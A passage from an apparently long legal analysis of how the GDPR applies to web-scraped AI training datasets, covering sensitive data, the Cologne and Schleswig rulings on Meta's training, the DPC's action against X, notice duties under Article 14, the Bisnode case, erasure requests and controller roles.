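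| During development | Make the model resistant to attacks that extract sensitive data, test it, and filter its output |
| In use | Monitor the output constantly, and if sensitive data appear, act at once, for example by strengthening filters or restricting certain prompts |

The controller must also check regularly that these measures work, keep them in line with the state of the art, and be able to prove that it meets all four conditions. If developers find a reliable way to remove specific data from a trained model, the EDPB expects them to consider using it.

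These duties will become more demanding as detection improves. As filtering with large language models gets cheaper, a builder will find it harder to argue that it could not tell what its corpus contained. The draft does not specify whether "capabilities" depend on the controller's budget, which matters greatly to a small company competing with a large laboratory.

Lawyers disagree about how much the draft permits. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* reads it as requiring an exception under Article 9(2) for intentional processing, but not necessarily for residual processing. Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* says accidental collection remains prohibited unless an exception applies, although the controller may be able to justify it by analogy with *GC and Others*. The draft supports both readings. It requires an exception for "intended" scraping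 of sensitive data, but also says that residual processing is unlawful if EU data protection law cannot justify it, and that the ruling does not create a general exemption. The European Commission has proposed an express exception for residual sensitive data, which would settle part of this disagreement.

### Is a training dataset like a search engine?

Search engines and web corpora start with the same kind of crawl, and neither a search engine operator nor a dataset developer can know in advance which pages mention an illness. If the law excuses Google from checking every page beforehand, there seems to be little reason to require this of a developer running a similar crawler.

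A corpus may also affect each person less than a search engine does. Unlike a search for someone's name, a sentence in a file of several billion documents does not produce a profile of that person, and a well-filtered model may never repeat it. Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system* reports that the CNIL has accepted the analogy with search engines. According to the report, the CNIL considers that residual, unintended collection of sensitive data is not unlawful in itself, but that a controller must act immediately once it becomes aware of such data. A court in Cologne also drew on the search-engine ruling when it considered Meta's AI training in 2025.

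Search engines and trained models differ mainly in what can be done after someone complains. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that the Court could be flexible because a search engine can always undo the harm to an individual. Google can remove a link from the results for a name, and the person can check that it has gone. A trained model offers no equivalent remedy, so in Privacy World's view the EDPB has adopted the Court's flexibility without the remedy that justified it.

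This objection is convincing for models but weaker for datasets. A builder who still holds the text can find a page and delete it, just as Google can remove a link. The analogy is therefore most plausible after the crawl and before training starts. It would be reasonable to expect builders to search most thoroughly for sensitive data then, rather than rely on output filters later.

Search engines also have a different public function. When Google receives a request to remove a link to sensitive data, it has to consider whether keeping the link is strictly necessary to protect the freedom of information of people who might search for that name. People who search for a politician's name want information about that politician, whereas a model can learn grammar from a patient's story without the patient's identity, though its developer could say that the model also gives people access to information.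 The EDPB requires "relevant similarities" without saying which ones are relevant, so a company cannot easily predict whether it meets even the first condition.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that if a controller collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, even one sensitive item means that Article 9 prohibits processing the entire set, unless an exception applies. A single diagnosis could therefore make billions of pages unlawful to process if the whole crawl counts as one set, but it would affect only the page it appears on if each page counts separately.

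The EDPB does not discuss this passage in its section on special categories. It could answer that *GC and Others* determines when the ban applies, so a controller that meets the four conditions does not breach it merely because its crawler picked up a diagnosis. But Meta's case was about collecting data on people's online activity, not running a search engine, and the Court did not consider web crawls. Until the Court rules on a web crawl, a company that relies on the EDPB's analogy is taking a real legal risk.

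### Builders who meet only some of the conditions

A builder must meet all four conditions. If it fails one, the ordinary ban applies, and scraping the sensitive data is unlawful without an Article 9 exception. In the balancing test, by contrast, a strong safeguard can make up for a weakness elsewhere.

A company that scrapes patient forums to train a medical chatbot fails the second condition, because it wants descriptions of people's symptoms. Output filters would not change that. It would need the patients' explicit consent, or evidence that each had manifestly made the information public. It could also try to anonymise the posts, but it would already have processed health data by collecting them.

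The operator of a general crawler may have no interest in anyone's health, but masking only email addresses and phone numbers does not keep special categories of data out of the dataset. An operator that masks nothing else fails the fourth condition and, under the EDPB's definition, probably the second as well.

Small datasets tend to fail the third condition. The shop reviews that Şilcenco and colleagues collected were few enough for a team to read. If one reviewer complained that his wheelchair would not fit through the door, and readers could identify him from the original review, the text would contain health data. The EDPB's guidelines do not formally apply to academic projects, but a university would struggle to argue that nobody could have checked the reviews. The university could delete such a review, or rely on the exception if the reviewer had clearly chosen to make his disability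 public.

A builder that publishes a dataset without training a model can carry out the duties before and after collection, but not those that involve testing a model or monitoring its output. It also has trouble meeting the fourth condition, on preventing sensitive data from spreading. If it releases the full text, anyone who downloads the dataset receives every diagnosis that the filters missed.

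## How courts and regulators judged training on public social media posts

In May 2025, a German consumer organisation asked a court to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court considered the rules on both legitimate interest and sensitive data. It ruled for Meta, partly because Meta could warn its users and let them object, which most scrapers cannot do.

### Meta's plan, pause and restart

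In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead authority under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, that it planned to train its large language model on European users' data (*DPC statement on Meta AI*, 2025). Most users learned of the plan in June, from emails about a new privacy policy that would take effect on 26 June. noyb, the privacy organisation founded by Maximilian Schrems, complained to authorities in 11 countries. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's critique of the litigation, recounts noyb's objection that the new policy covered non-public as well as public data. Meta then said that it would use only public content, and none from users under 18.

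Meta agreed that month to pause its plan. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the DPC with securing the pause, which lasted nearly a year. During the pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, and Meta revised its plan. RTÉ reported that the DPC's list of improvements included clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period and information on how to make old posts private. Meta also added de-identification of the training data and filters on the model's output.

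On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would soon start training, and it later set the start date for 27 May. The plan covered everything that adults had shared publicly since opening their accounts, including comments, profile pictures, Marketplace reviews, videos and activity in public groups. It also covered people's conversations with Meta's AI features.

DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that the Dutch authority questioned whether an opt-out was legally sound. In a statement published on 21 May, the DPC raised no objection to the start date but required Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked. The DPC had decided not to stop the training for the time being, but this was not a finding that the training was lawful.

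### The urgent application in Cologne

The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW) applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May 2025 for an interim injunction against Meta's Irish subsidiary. The GDPR's one-stop-shop did not prevent the application, because it divides work among regulators, not courts. According to IPRspr's *OLG Köln, Urt. vom 23.05.2025* (2025), the GDPR gives German courts jurisdiction when the people affected live in Germany. The judges heard the case (15 UKl 2/25) on 22 May and rejected the application the next day.

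A German court makes only a summary assessment in urgent proceedings. Meta had to prove that the processing was necessary, but it only had to show that the relevant facts were more likely true than not. The consumer centre challenged only the use of public posts, so the judges did not rule on the use of conversations with Meta's AI.

The judges readily found that Meta met the first condition of legitimate interest. Meta wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday and draft texts, and that was familiar with regional customs. The judges found this interest specific enough, and present rather than speculative because Meta was about to start.

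The consumer centre argued that using public posts was not necessary because Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's interactions with its AI. It also argued that, to show necessity, Meta had to justify every item of data. The judges replied that legitimate interest can in principle justify AI training, so a court should not attach conditions that nobody could meet. They saw no sufficiently reliable alternative, based on the evidence available in an urgent case.

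The Cologne court considered web scraping as one alternative but rejected it for two reasons. Scraping would interfere much more seriously with people's rights, since Meta's safeguards would not apply, and it would not supply the regional material Meta wanted. A dataset builder who cites the ruling in support of scraping would have to show why this reasoning does not apply to their case.

Public availability helped Meta considerably in the balancing test. Anyone could already read the posts, and search engines could find them, so the judges did not generally expect training to cause new social or professional harm by disclosing them. They weighed this against the risk that the model would memorise personal data and reveal it to a vast number of users. They also accepted that Meta could delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent. They did not weigh later misuse, such as disinformation,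 because they considered it too hard to foresee and thought separate legal action could address it.

The judges gave heavy weight to the objection form. Users could make their posts private, or leave them public and object only to AI training, and they had about six weeks to do either before training began. Based on a Meta manager's statement, the judges accepted that the form worked, apart from ordinary error rates. Pesch reports that this statement did not meet German law's formal requirements for sworn evidence.

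### Old posts and other people's data

The judges found that Facebook and Instagram users expected AI training only on posts from 26 June 2024 onwards, when Meta had first planned to begin training. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who gave evidence, would have put the date at 27 May 2025.

For older posts, the judges pointed out that much of the public knew nothing about AI training for a long time. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people might have expected scrapers to use public web pages, but social networks often promise protection against scraping, and Meta's own terms did so. Meta submitted press releases from large AI companies to show that scraping was common practice. The press releases did not help Meta's case, because an industry's practices, which may themselves be abusive, do not determine what people can reasonably expect.

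The judges still allowed Meta to use the old posts because the people who wrote them could object. They also gave great weight to Meta's interest, citing the EU's stated aim in the AI Act of becoming a world leader in trustworthy AI.

A commentary published just before the ruling, *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, argues that the objection to training on old posts "proves far too much", because if people must have foreseen a technology before anyone can use their data for it, the GDPR would have outlawed search engines in 1998. The Cologne judges avoided that result by counting users' lack of expectation against Meta without treating it as decisive. But their solution depends on users being able to object before training. People who posted on forums in 2012 did not expect AI training either, and a scraper who collects their posts usually gives them no form for objecting.

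The form also did little for people who appear in someone else's posts. If a man posts a photo of a colleague at a party, only he can withdraw it from training. Nobody could object on behalf of an institutional account, such as a kindergarten's page. The judges acknowledged that the people shown on such pages could not protect themselves, but considered the interference with their rights fairly slight. They reasoned that information that appears only once in a huge dataset will probably never surface in the model's output. But the models that Borkar and colleagues tested reproduced some email addresses that had appeared only once in their training text. Meta also promised to leave deleted data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade.

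Commentators also disagree about whether Meta let non-users opt out. The commentary on old posts says that they could opt out unconditionally. Pesch says that Meta had no procedure for objecting to the use of data in other people's accounts, and quotes information from September 2025 in which Meta warned that it might still use such data about people who had objected. The judges' finding is closer to Pesch's account.

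### Sensitive data

The judges were certain that the training data would include special categories of data, and both sides agreed that de-identification would not make the data anonymous. The judges applied the exception for data manifestly made public to what users had posted about themselves on public accounts, reasoning that an average user must know that anyone can read a public post. They did not ask whether each user had deliberately chosen the public setting, although the Court of Justice had stressed that choice in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*.

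The exception could not cover posts about other people, and under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the Article 9 prohibition if it cannot be separated from the rest. The judges relied on the search-engine ruling, *GC and Others*, to hold that where training does not target sensitive data, the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data. They distinguished *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* because it concerned personalised advertising.

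The judges also inferred from the AI Act that lawmakers did not consider such training unlawful. When lawmakers wrote the Act, they knew that generative models need enormous amounts of text and that scraping can pick up sensitive data, yet they included no rule to permit it. This is the weakest part of the judgment. As the judges noted earlier, the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the lack of such a rule in the Act is little evidence about an express prohibition in the GDPR. The AI Act does contain an exception for certain uses of sensitive data in high-risk systems, so one could just as well conclude that lawmakers wrote an exception where they wanted one.

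Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

### A second court disagrees about Article 9

The Dutch foundation SOMI made an urgent application to another German court on 27 June 2025, a month after training had begun. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) dismissed it on 12 August because SOMI had waited too long. SOMI had known of the plan since April, and German courts generally expect an urgent application within about a month.

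The Schleswig judges therefore did not have to decide whether the training was lawful, but commented on it anyway. They thought Meta was very likely breaching Article 9 with respect to people without accounts whose sensitive data others had posted without consent. They did not think a balance of interests could justify that. Meta had conceded that its model might output personal data about private individuals, though it called the probability extremely low. The judges took this concession as a sign that both the training set and the model contained such data.

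They also identified a difference between training datasets and search engines that undermines the Cologne solution. A person can search for her own name and see which links Google shows, but she cannot check whether a training dataset contains a post about her illness. A prohibition that applies only after she complains gives her little protection if she never learns that the post is in the dataset.

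Neither ruling settles the question. The Schleswig comments were not needed for the result, so they carry less weight than a decision on the point would. The Cologne judgment is final, as the law firm Loschelder (2025) notes, but it only refuses an interim injunction between two parties. Other courts and data protection authorities can disagree with it, and so can the Cologne court itself in full proceedings. The judges could not refer questions to the Court of Justice in an urgent case, and said a reference would have to be considered in the main proceedings. Pesch was still awaiting those in September 2025, and no judgment in them appears to have followed by December 2026.

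According to Pesch, Hamburg's commissioner announced at the hearing that he would start an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany, but after the judgment he dropped the plan in favour of a consistent European position.

Pesch also reports that the judges appeared to favour the consumer centre at the hearing. They suggested that Meta postpone training by two or three months and said that its plan clearly violated the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services. The next day they held that this law covers only the deliberate linking of the same person's data, which Meta was not doing. Her account comes from two people who attended, one of whom was involved on the consumer centre's side. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, but such a quick reversal on a hard question is another reason not to rely too heavily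 on the ruling.

A Facebook and Instagram user relied on the same competition law in urgent proceedings in Amsterdam in June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms*, he claimed that he refused to log in to reach the objection form, objected by email instead and received an error message. The summary does not include the outcome.

### X and Grok

The DPC responded more forcefully to X than to Meta. In July 2024 a policy change let X use public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI (Engadget, *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*). Pesch says that users mostly found out from another user's viral post. Meta had told the DPC of its plan in advance and agreed to wait, whereas X had already begun.

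In August the DPC urgently applied to the Irish High Court to halt the processing. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers against AI training before. X undertook to suspend its use of personal data from European users' public posts to train Grok, and the case ended in September when X agreed to make that undertaking permanent. According to Pinsent Masons, X also deleted the data it had already used. Because the case ended by agreement, the High Court never ruled on whether the training was lawful.

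The DPC returned to that question in April 2025, when it opened an inquiry into X's use of publicly accessible posts by people in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. The Data Protection Commission (2025) said it would determine whether X had lawfully processed the posts to train the Grok models, and would also examine transparency. The DPC plainly did not assume that public access to the posts made the processing lawful. It does not appear to have published a decision. A second inquiry into X, which the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened in February 2026, concerns sexualised images created with Grok, not the training data.

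### What a platform can do that a scraper cannot

Meta and X trained on posts they already held, from people with accounts on their own services. Someone who scrapes the open web processes similar text, which often contains the same kinds of sensitive details and information about people who didn't write it. But they can't rely on most of what Meta used to defend itself in Cologne.

| Point in the Cologne judgment | Meta | A typical open-web scraper |
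|---|---|---|
| Notice before training | Emails and in-app messages to users | No contact details for most authors |
| Objection | A form linked to each account | At best a public opt-out list, which few people will know about |
| Withdrawing posts | Users can make them private before training | Deleting the original does not remove a copy already taken |
| Children | Excludes accounts registered to under-18s, though some give a false age | Usually no record of an author's age |
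| People mentioned by others | Little protection | Little protection |

According to the commentary on old posts, privacy campaigners respond to this difference in a contradictory way. They demand consent from a platform that can contact its users, but seem to accept that a scraper can rely on legitimate interest even though it cannot contact the people whose posts it collects. The developer who can offer people more protection therefore faces the stricter rule.

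Meta could have asked its users first, just as the tennis association in *KNLTB* could have asked its members. The better argument for treating Meta differently is that asking would not have worked equally well, since far fewer people would probably have agreed than failed to object, and users could not have consented for the people they mention. A scraper does not gain from being unable to ask. Having no contact with people removes one alternative at the necessity stage, but it counts against the scraper in the balancing test because the scraper has fewer safeguards to offer.

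If the operator of the forum in the sample thread wanted to train a model on ten years of posts, it could email the members, wait six weeks and leave out anyone who objected. Under the Cologne approach, it would then have a reasonable case for using even the oldest posts. A company that scraped the same thread would have only usernames, and could contact the members only by posting on the forum or asking the operator for help. Neither the operator nor the company could easily reach the ex-husband whose drinking a member described in 2016.

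A platform can also collect text from outside its own service. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta changed its terms for business accounts to let it use content from websites connected to those accounts. After protests, Meta removed the word "train" from the list of permitted uses, limited those uses to advertising and business products, and postponed the change to 20 November. Cole found that people in the EU and UK could still object to Meta's use of their information for AI, but is wrong that the GDPR requires explicit consent for the use of personal data. A business that accepts the new terms can license the text of its own website, but it cannot agree on behalf of the employees and customers named there, who may have no Meta account through which to object.

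## Telling people, and honouring objections and erasure requests

Meta could email its users before it trained on their posts, but a builder that scrapes the open web cannot contact most of the people in its dataset. Article 14 of the GDPR still requires the builder to inform them, because it applies whenever a controller gets personal data from a source other than the data subject, including a public website.

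### What Article 14 requires

A controller must tell people who it is and how to reach it, why and on what legal basis it is using their data, what kinds of data it has, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them. It must explain their rights, including the right to complain to an authority, and say where it got the data. If it relies on legitimate interest, it must name the interest.

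According to CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026), the controller must inform people within a month of obtaining their data, or sooner if it contacts them or passes the data to someone else before then. A builder who publishes a dataset ten days after the crawl therefore has only those ten days to inform them.

One exception to the duty to inform people covers those who already have the information. Someone who wrote a public post falls under it only if they know who copied the post and why. The CNIL suggests that publishers could help to inform people. For example, an online education service could tell its customers that a named company will use their data to develop an AI system for teachers, and link to that company's notice.

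Most builders would have to rely on Article 14(5)(b), which applies if informing people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. A controller that qualifies does not have to contact people individually, but it must still protect their interests and publish the information.

WP29, the EDPB's predecessor, interpreted this exception narrowly in its transparency guidelines, which the EDPB later endorsed. It expected cases where informing people is truly impossible to be very rare. To claim disproportionate effort, a controller has to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not being told, and document the result. Relevant factors under Recital 62 of the GDPR include the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. In WP29's example, historians tracing family lines with a 50-year-old dataset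 of 20,000 people and no contact details would not have to track down each person.

A controller that claims serious impairment must show that the notice alone would defeat the purpose of the processing. For example, a bank would defeat the purpose of reporting a customer for suspected money laundering if it warned the customer about the report. Telling people about a text dataset may lead some of them to object, but it would hardly make the dataset useless.

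### Twenty years of posts, or 5,000 named members

In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB tells controllers to weigh these factors for the dataset as a whole, not for each item in it. Examples 2 and 3 in the draft have opposite results.

| | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training an AI model | Fine-tuning a language model |
| Source | Many sources, such as social media and forums | One closed user group |
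| People | Thousands or millions | 5,000 |
| Age of the data | Up to 20 years | Up to two years |
| Identifiers | No direct identifiers | Full names, email addresses and participant IDs |
| Result | A public notice and safeguards are enough | The developer must inform each person |

The group in Example 3 is closed, but the EDPB's reasoning depends on the data being recent and contact details being available. It would apply equally to an open mailing-list archive that shows its members' email addresses.

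Example 2 is less helpful to builders than it looks, because its developer excludes pages on which people are directly identifiable as a safeguard. An ordinary web corpus contains millions of pages that name people, so it matches neither example.

If the data identify people directly, the CNIL expects the builder to consider case by case whether to look for a way to contact them, such as a website's messaging system. It does not accept a large volume of data as sufficient reason by itself not to notify people individually. But it considers individual notice disproportionate in most cases where a builder lawfully collects low-risk data from many websites for a large language model, and the people concerned must know that their data are public. The same usually applies to posts under a pseudonym if the builder does not keep the pseudonym.

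A builder that deletes email addresses and usernames therefore has a stronger claim to the exception and also holds less personal data. A builder that keeps the sample council minutes unredacted has the residents' names and home addresses, and would have to explain why it could not write to them.

### What a public notice must contain

A builder who uses the exception must publish everything that an individual notice would have contained. The EDPB also wants the notice to describe the crawler and list the sources. If a complete list would take disproportionate effort, the builder should list as many sources as possible and explain which types are missing and why. The EDPB considers it good practice to publish the domain names and page addresses in a searchable form, with the dates of collection.

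The CNIL asks for less. If a builder used many sources, the CNIL generally accepts categories, such as press sites or specialised forums, or the names of a few main sources. It also wants people to be able to work out whether the processing affects them, but someone who reads that a company scraped "discussion forums" cannot tell whether that includes the one she uses, as she could with a searchable list.

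A developer who reuses another organisation's dataset should link to that organisation and explain how it collected the data. The notice can be part of a datasheet if it is easy to find and understand. A datasheet that discloses only that the builder used publicly available information would give people one of the dozen or so details they are entitled to.

### The Bisnode case

The Polish courts have considered the argument that a company need not inform people because their data were public and informing them would cost too much. Bisnode, a business information company now part of Dun & Bradstreet, collected data about sole traders and company officers from public registers and used them to make reports and contact lists for clients. Inside Privacy's *Polish Supervisory Authority issues GDPR fine for data scraping without informing individuals* reports that it had about 7.6 million records.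 In April 2018 it emailed the roughly 680,000 people whose email addresses it had. For the other 6.5 million or so, it only put a notice on its website.

Bisnode argued that the data were public, limited to contact details and secure, and that the risk to people was low. It estimated that registered letters would cost more than €7.8 million, or about €1.20 per person. According to Bird & Bird's *A million PLN fine for GDPR*, this was 97% of the company's turnover.

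Poland's data protection authority, UODO, rejected these arguments in March 2019. It fined Bisnode about 943,000 zlotys (€220,000) and gave it three months to inform the people it had left out. EDPB's *First fine imposed by the President of the Personal Data Protection Office* (2019) reproduces the authority's reasons. Bisnode had postal addresses and phone numbers, so it could have contacted people, and the law did not require registered mail. The authority found the breach intentional because Bisnode knew of its duty. But it did not expect Bisnode to search for missing contact details, so Bisnode did not have to notify company officers, whose contact details were not in the registers.

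The authority also pointed out that more than 12,000 of the people Bisnode had informed objected. It said Bisnode had informed about 90,000 people, which would mean that 13% objected. IAPP's *Polish court overturns DPA's first GDPR fine* gives 682,000, which would mean that 1.8% did. The 682,000 figure fits better with the other accounts of how many emails Bisnode sent.

Bisnode appealed, and in December 2019 a Warsaw court upheld the order to inform people who were running a business or had suspended one. The judges held that expense does not count as disproportionate effort, a term they limited to cases where informing people is possible but extremely difficult. They annulled the order for former traders because the authority had not checked whether Bisnode could still reach them. Since the order now covered fewer people, they also annulled the fine and told the authority to reconsider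 it.

Poland's Supreme Administrative Court dismissed Bisnode's further appeal in 2023 (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny, *III OSK 2538/21*). The judges said that traders appear in the register because the law obliges them to, and that this does not mean they agree to companies using their data for other purposes. They also considered the scale and cost of informing people irrelevant, because otherwise a company that used millions of people's data could avoid a duty that a small company had to fulfil.

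According to its announcement *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision of the Personal Data Protection* (2023), UODO still had to reconsider the fine and the position of former traders, so the outcome was less complete than the title suggests. UODO also stresses that it had never objected to the collection of data from public registers, only to the failure to inform people.

Poland's Supreme Administrative Court read the exception more strictly than the EDPB. It held that the exception does not cover processing that serves no public interest, which excluded Bisnode's commercial business. The EDPB's Example 2 lets an AI developer use the exception without requiring a public interest. The court's view of scale is also hard to reconcile with Recital 62, which mentions the number of people. The judges saw no need to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice, so a commercial dataset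 builder in Poland cannot safely rely on Example 2.

Bird & Bird argued that such a large expense should count as disproportionate, especially since sole traders can expect some business reuse of their public data. But the 97% figure was based on the cost of registered letters, which the authority did not require. Unlike Bisnode, most crawler operators have no contact details for most of the people in their data.

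### One person's request

Suppose a company has scraped the sample forum, removed the usernames and published the posts in a dataset. A colleague has now recognised Anna, the member who discussed her divorce, job and village for ten years, and she wants her posts taken out.

Anna can ask for access or erasure orally or in writing. The company has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. It may reply that it doesn't know which posts are hers. Under Article 11, a controller does not have to keep identifying information just to answer requests. If the company can show that it cannot identify Anna, it does not have to give her access or erase her data unless she supplies information that lets it find her posts.

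The CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) suggests that people could supply a username, but the company deleted the usernames. Anna can instead send a link to the thread or a sentence from one of her posts, and the company can search for either. The CNIL expects scrapers to keep the address of every page they copy so they can tell people where the data came from. A builder will therefore find it hard to rely on Article 11 against someone who knows what she wrote. The company may need proof that the account is Anna's, which she could give by temporarily adding a code to her forum profile.

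Article 15 entitles Anna to a free copy of her data. According to the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, this includes extracts from a training dataset if she needs them to exercise her other rights. The CNIL recommends including annotations, so if a filter labelled one of her posts as toxic, she should see the label. The company may have to leave out what other members wrote.

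Anna can also ask who has received her data. In case C-154/21 (2023), the Court of Justice held that people can demand the recipients' names, not just the categories of recipient. The company may give only the categories if it cannot identify the recipients, for example because anyone could download the dataset without an account.

Because the company relies on legitimate interest, Anna can object under Article 21 on grounds relating to her situation. Her colleague's discovery is a good reason, and the CNIL gives the example of statements that someone posted as a minor. The company must then stop using her posts unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh hers. It could hardly claim a compelling need for them if it also argued, as builders often do, that each person's text makes little difference to a huge corpus.

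If her objection succeeds, Article 17 requires the company to erase the posts. It also requires erasure in other cases, such as when the company processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs them. Anna's ex-husband could use the same rights to have her description of his drinking removed, even if she wants it to stay. He would have more trouble finding it, since he may not know her username and she may call him only "my ex".

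### Copies and trained models

Erasing Anna's posts from the company's files does not remove them from copies that others have downloaded. Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient about the erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Because the company published the data, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers who have copies.

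The CNIL recommends keeping download logs and using the dataset's licence to require users to carry out deletions. A builder who allows anonymous downloads can do little more than publish a list of deleted items, but anyone who kept the old version could use that list to find the passages people wanted removed. Releasing only web addresses, as *RefinedGAW*'s builders did, avoids some of this problem.

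If a developer has already trained a model on Anna's posts, the model may contain some of her data. The CNIL accepts that developers usually cannot find one person's data among a model's parameters. It recommends that they test the model with prompts based on what the person tells them, and inform the person if they cannot rule out that the model memorised some of that person's data.

A developer that still has the training data can remove the posts and train the model again. The CNIL wants developers to consider this unless it would be disproportionate, which depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure could cause. One round of retraining could deal with many requests, but a developer that retrains once a year would often miss the three-month deadline and might have to filter the model's output in the meantime. The CNIL therefore advises leaving a reasonable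 period between compiling a dataset and training on it, during which someone's text is still easy to remove.

### Removal forms and opt-out lists

FineWeb-2's opt-out form and *Pile of Law*'s offer to take content down both depend on people finding out about the dataset.

The *Apertus* developers applied websites' robots.txt settings retroactively, without waiting for requests. But only a site's operator could choose those settings, so Anna could not have opted out on her own.

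The EDPB and the CNIL suggest opt-out lists. These work well for accounts, because a crawler can skip one username on one forum, but badly for names. Blocking "Anna Nowak" would remove text about every other Anna Nowak but keep a post that refers to her only as "my ex-wife". The builder would also have to store identifying details about people who don't want it to have any.

Bisnode's experience gives a rough idea of how many people might use such procedures if they knew about them. Even at the lower rate of 1.8%, a builder who contacted a million people would receive about 18,000 objections. Forum members may react differently from sole traders, but if a builder's removal form attracts only a few requests, that is more likely because few people know about the form than because hardly anyone objects.

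### When the page changes after the crawl

Suppose an appeal court acquits the man in the sample news report, and the newspaper corrects its article. The dataset would still contain the conviction. The newspaper probably does not know who copied the page, so the man would have to find the dataset's builder and ask for a correction himself.

Whether old text breaches the GDPR's accuracy principle depends on what the controller uses it for. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice held that a candidate cannot have a wrong exam answer corrected as inaccurate data, because the answer is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. Similarly, a researcher studying how newspapers report crime needs an old article's original wording. A developer who trains a chatbot on the same article has a weaker argument, because the chatbot may tell users that a man named in it is a criminal. The EDPB expects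 developers to consider the accuracy of a model's output as well as the stored text.

The EDPB recommends recording the date of collection and checking random samples before training. If an article in the dataset reports a man's conviction and he later wins his appeal, the date would show only that the article is old, and a random sample from billions of pages would be unlikely to include it. The dataset's builder could do more for him by revisiting pages about crimes before each new release. The builder would need the page addresses, which the CNIL already expects it to keep.

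A missing page is harder to interpret than a corrected one. *RefinedGAW*'s software could no longer download most of the original pages, so a builder who deleted every missing page could lose much of such a corpus, even though many of those pages may only have moved. If a single post disappears from a blog that still works, it is more likely that the author wanted to withdraw it. If the post was about her illness, the builder may also lose the Article 9 exception for data that "are manifestly made public". The present tense suggests that the data must still be public, although a builder could argue that one deliberate publication is enough.

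The Warsaw court linked accuracy to the duty to inform people. Bisnode claimed that it had no current addresses for former traders. The judges told the authority to consider whether the company could lawfully keep data that it admitted were out of date. A builder who argues that the people in a 20-year-old crawl are too hard to trace may have to answer the same question.

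## Publishing a dataset, reusing one, and the rules for research

A web page may pass through four or five organisations before its text trains a model. Under the GDPR, every controller in that chain needs its own purpose and legal basis, so it can't answer a complaint just by pointing to another organisation. It is not enough that *Pile of Law* relied on the courts and agencies that had published its sources, that a developer only downloaded a dataset, or that the dataset's publisher only tidied up a crawl.

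### Roles along the chain

Suppose a council posts the sample minutes, a crawler operator copies them, a publisher cleans the crawl and releases it as a dataset, a platform hosts the files, and a developer trains a model on them. The EDPB assigns roles by what each party does, regardless of what their contracts call them.

| Party | Usual role | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Controller for putting the minutes online | Nothing that others do with the minutes later |
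| Crawler operator | Controller, if it decides what to copy | Following a developer's documented instructions makes it a processor |
| Dataset publisher | Controller for cleaning and releasing the text | Setting the criteria with another party makes them joint controllers |
| Hosting platform | Unsettled | Using the files for its own purposes makes it a controller |
| Model developer | Controller for the training | Ordering the crawl makes it a controller for that too |

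A scraper that acts as a processor can still choose its own software. But according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a processor that sets its own purposes breaches the GDPR and becomes a controller for that processing. A scraper would do this if it sold a second copy of the crawl to another client.

Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains that two organisations can also be joint controllers when one only scrapes and the other only trains, if they agree on the collection criteria. Joint controllers must divide their duties in an agreement, but people can still send a request to either of them or claim compensation from either.

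An organisation can be a controller without handling the data, so a developer that orders a crawl and receives only the filtered text is also responsible for the unfiltered crawl. Paying for research does not by itself make a funder a controller. Individual researchers usually act for their university, which is the controller, but the EDPB accepts that a researcher with no affiliation may personally be the controller. This could apply to someone who scrapes a forum independently and uploads the result under her own name.

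The EDPB's draft on scraping does not discuss platforms that host other people's datasets. A platform that only stores files on the uploader's instructions resembles a processor. But in December 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* (C-492/23) that an online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in a user's advertisement, which falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The marketplace's terms allowed it to use and pass on what users posted, and the Court took this as a sign that it published the advertisement for its own commercial purposes. A dataset platform that shows previews of uploads and reserves similar rights could face the same argument, although a court might distinguish a huge text file from an advertisement.

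The draft also excludes data brokers, public bodies, and organisations that train on data they already hold, as Meta did. These parties have to look elsewhere for guidance on the GDPR. The exclusion of data brokers, to which EPIC objected, seems broad enough to cover a non-profit archive such as Common Crawl as well as companies that sell data.

### Why each use needs a purpose

The GDPR's purpose limitation principle forbids reusing personal data in a way that is incompatible with the original purpose. A controller that wants to reuse its data for something new therefore normally has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), unless it has consent or a specific law allows the reuse. The controller considers how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards it has.

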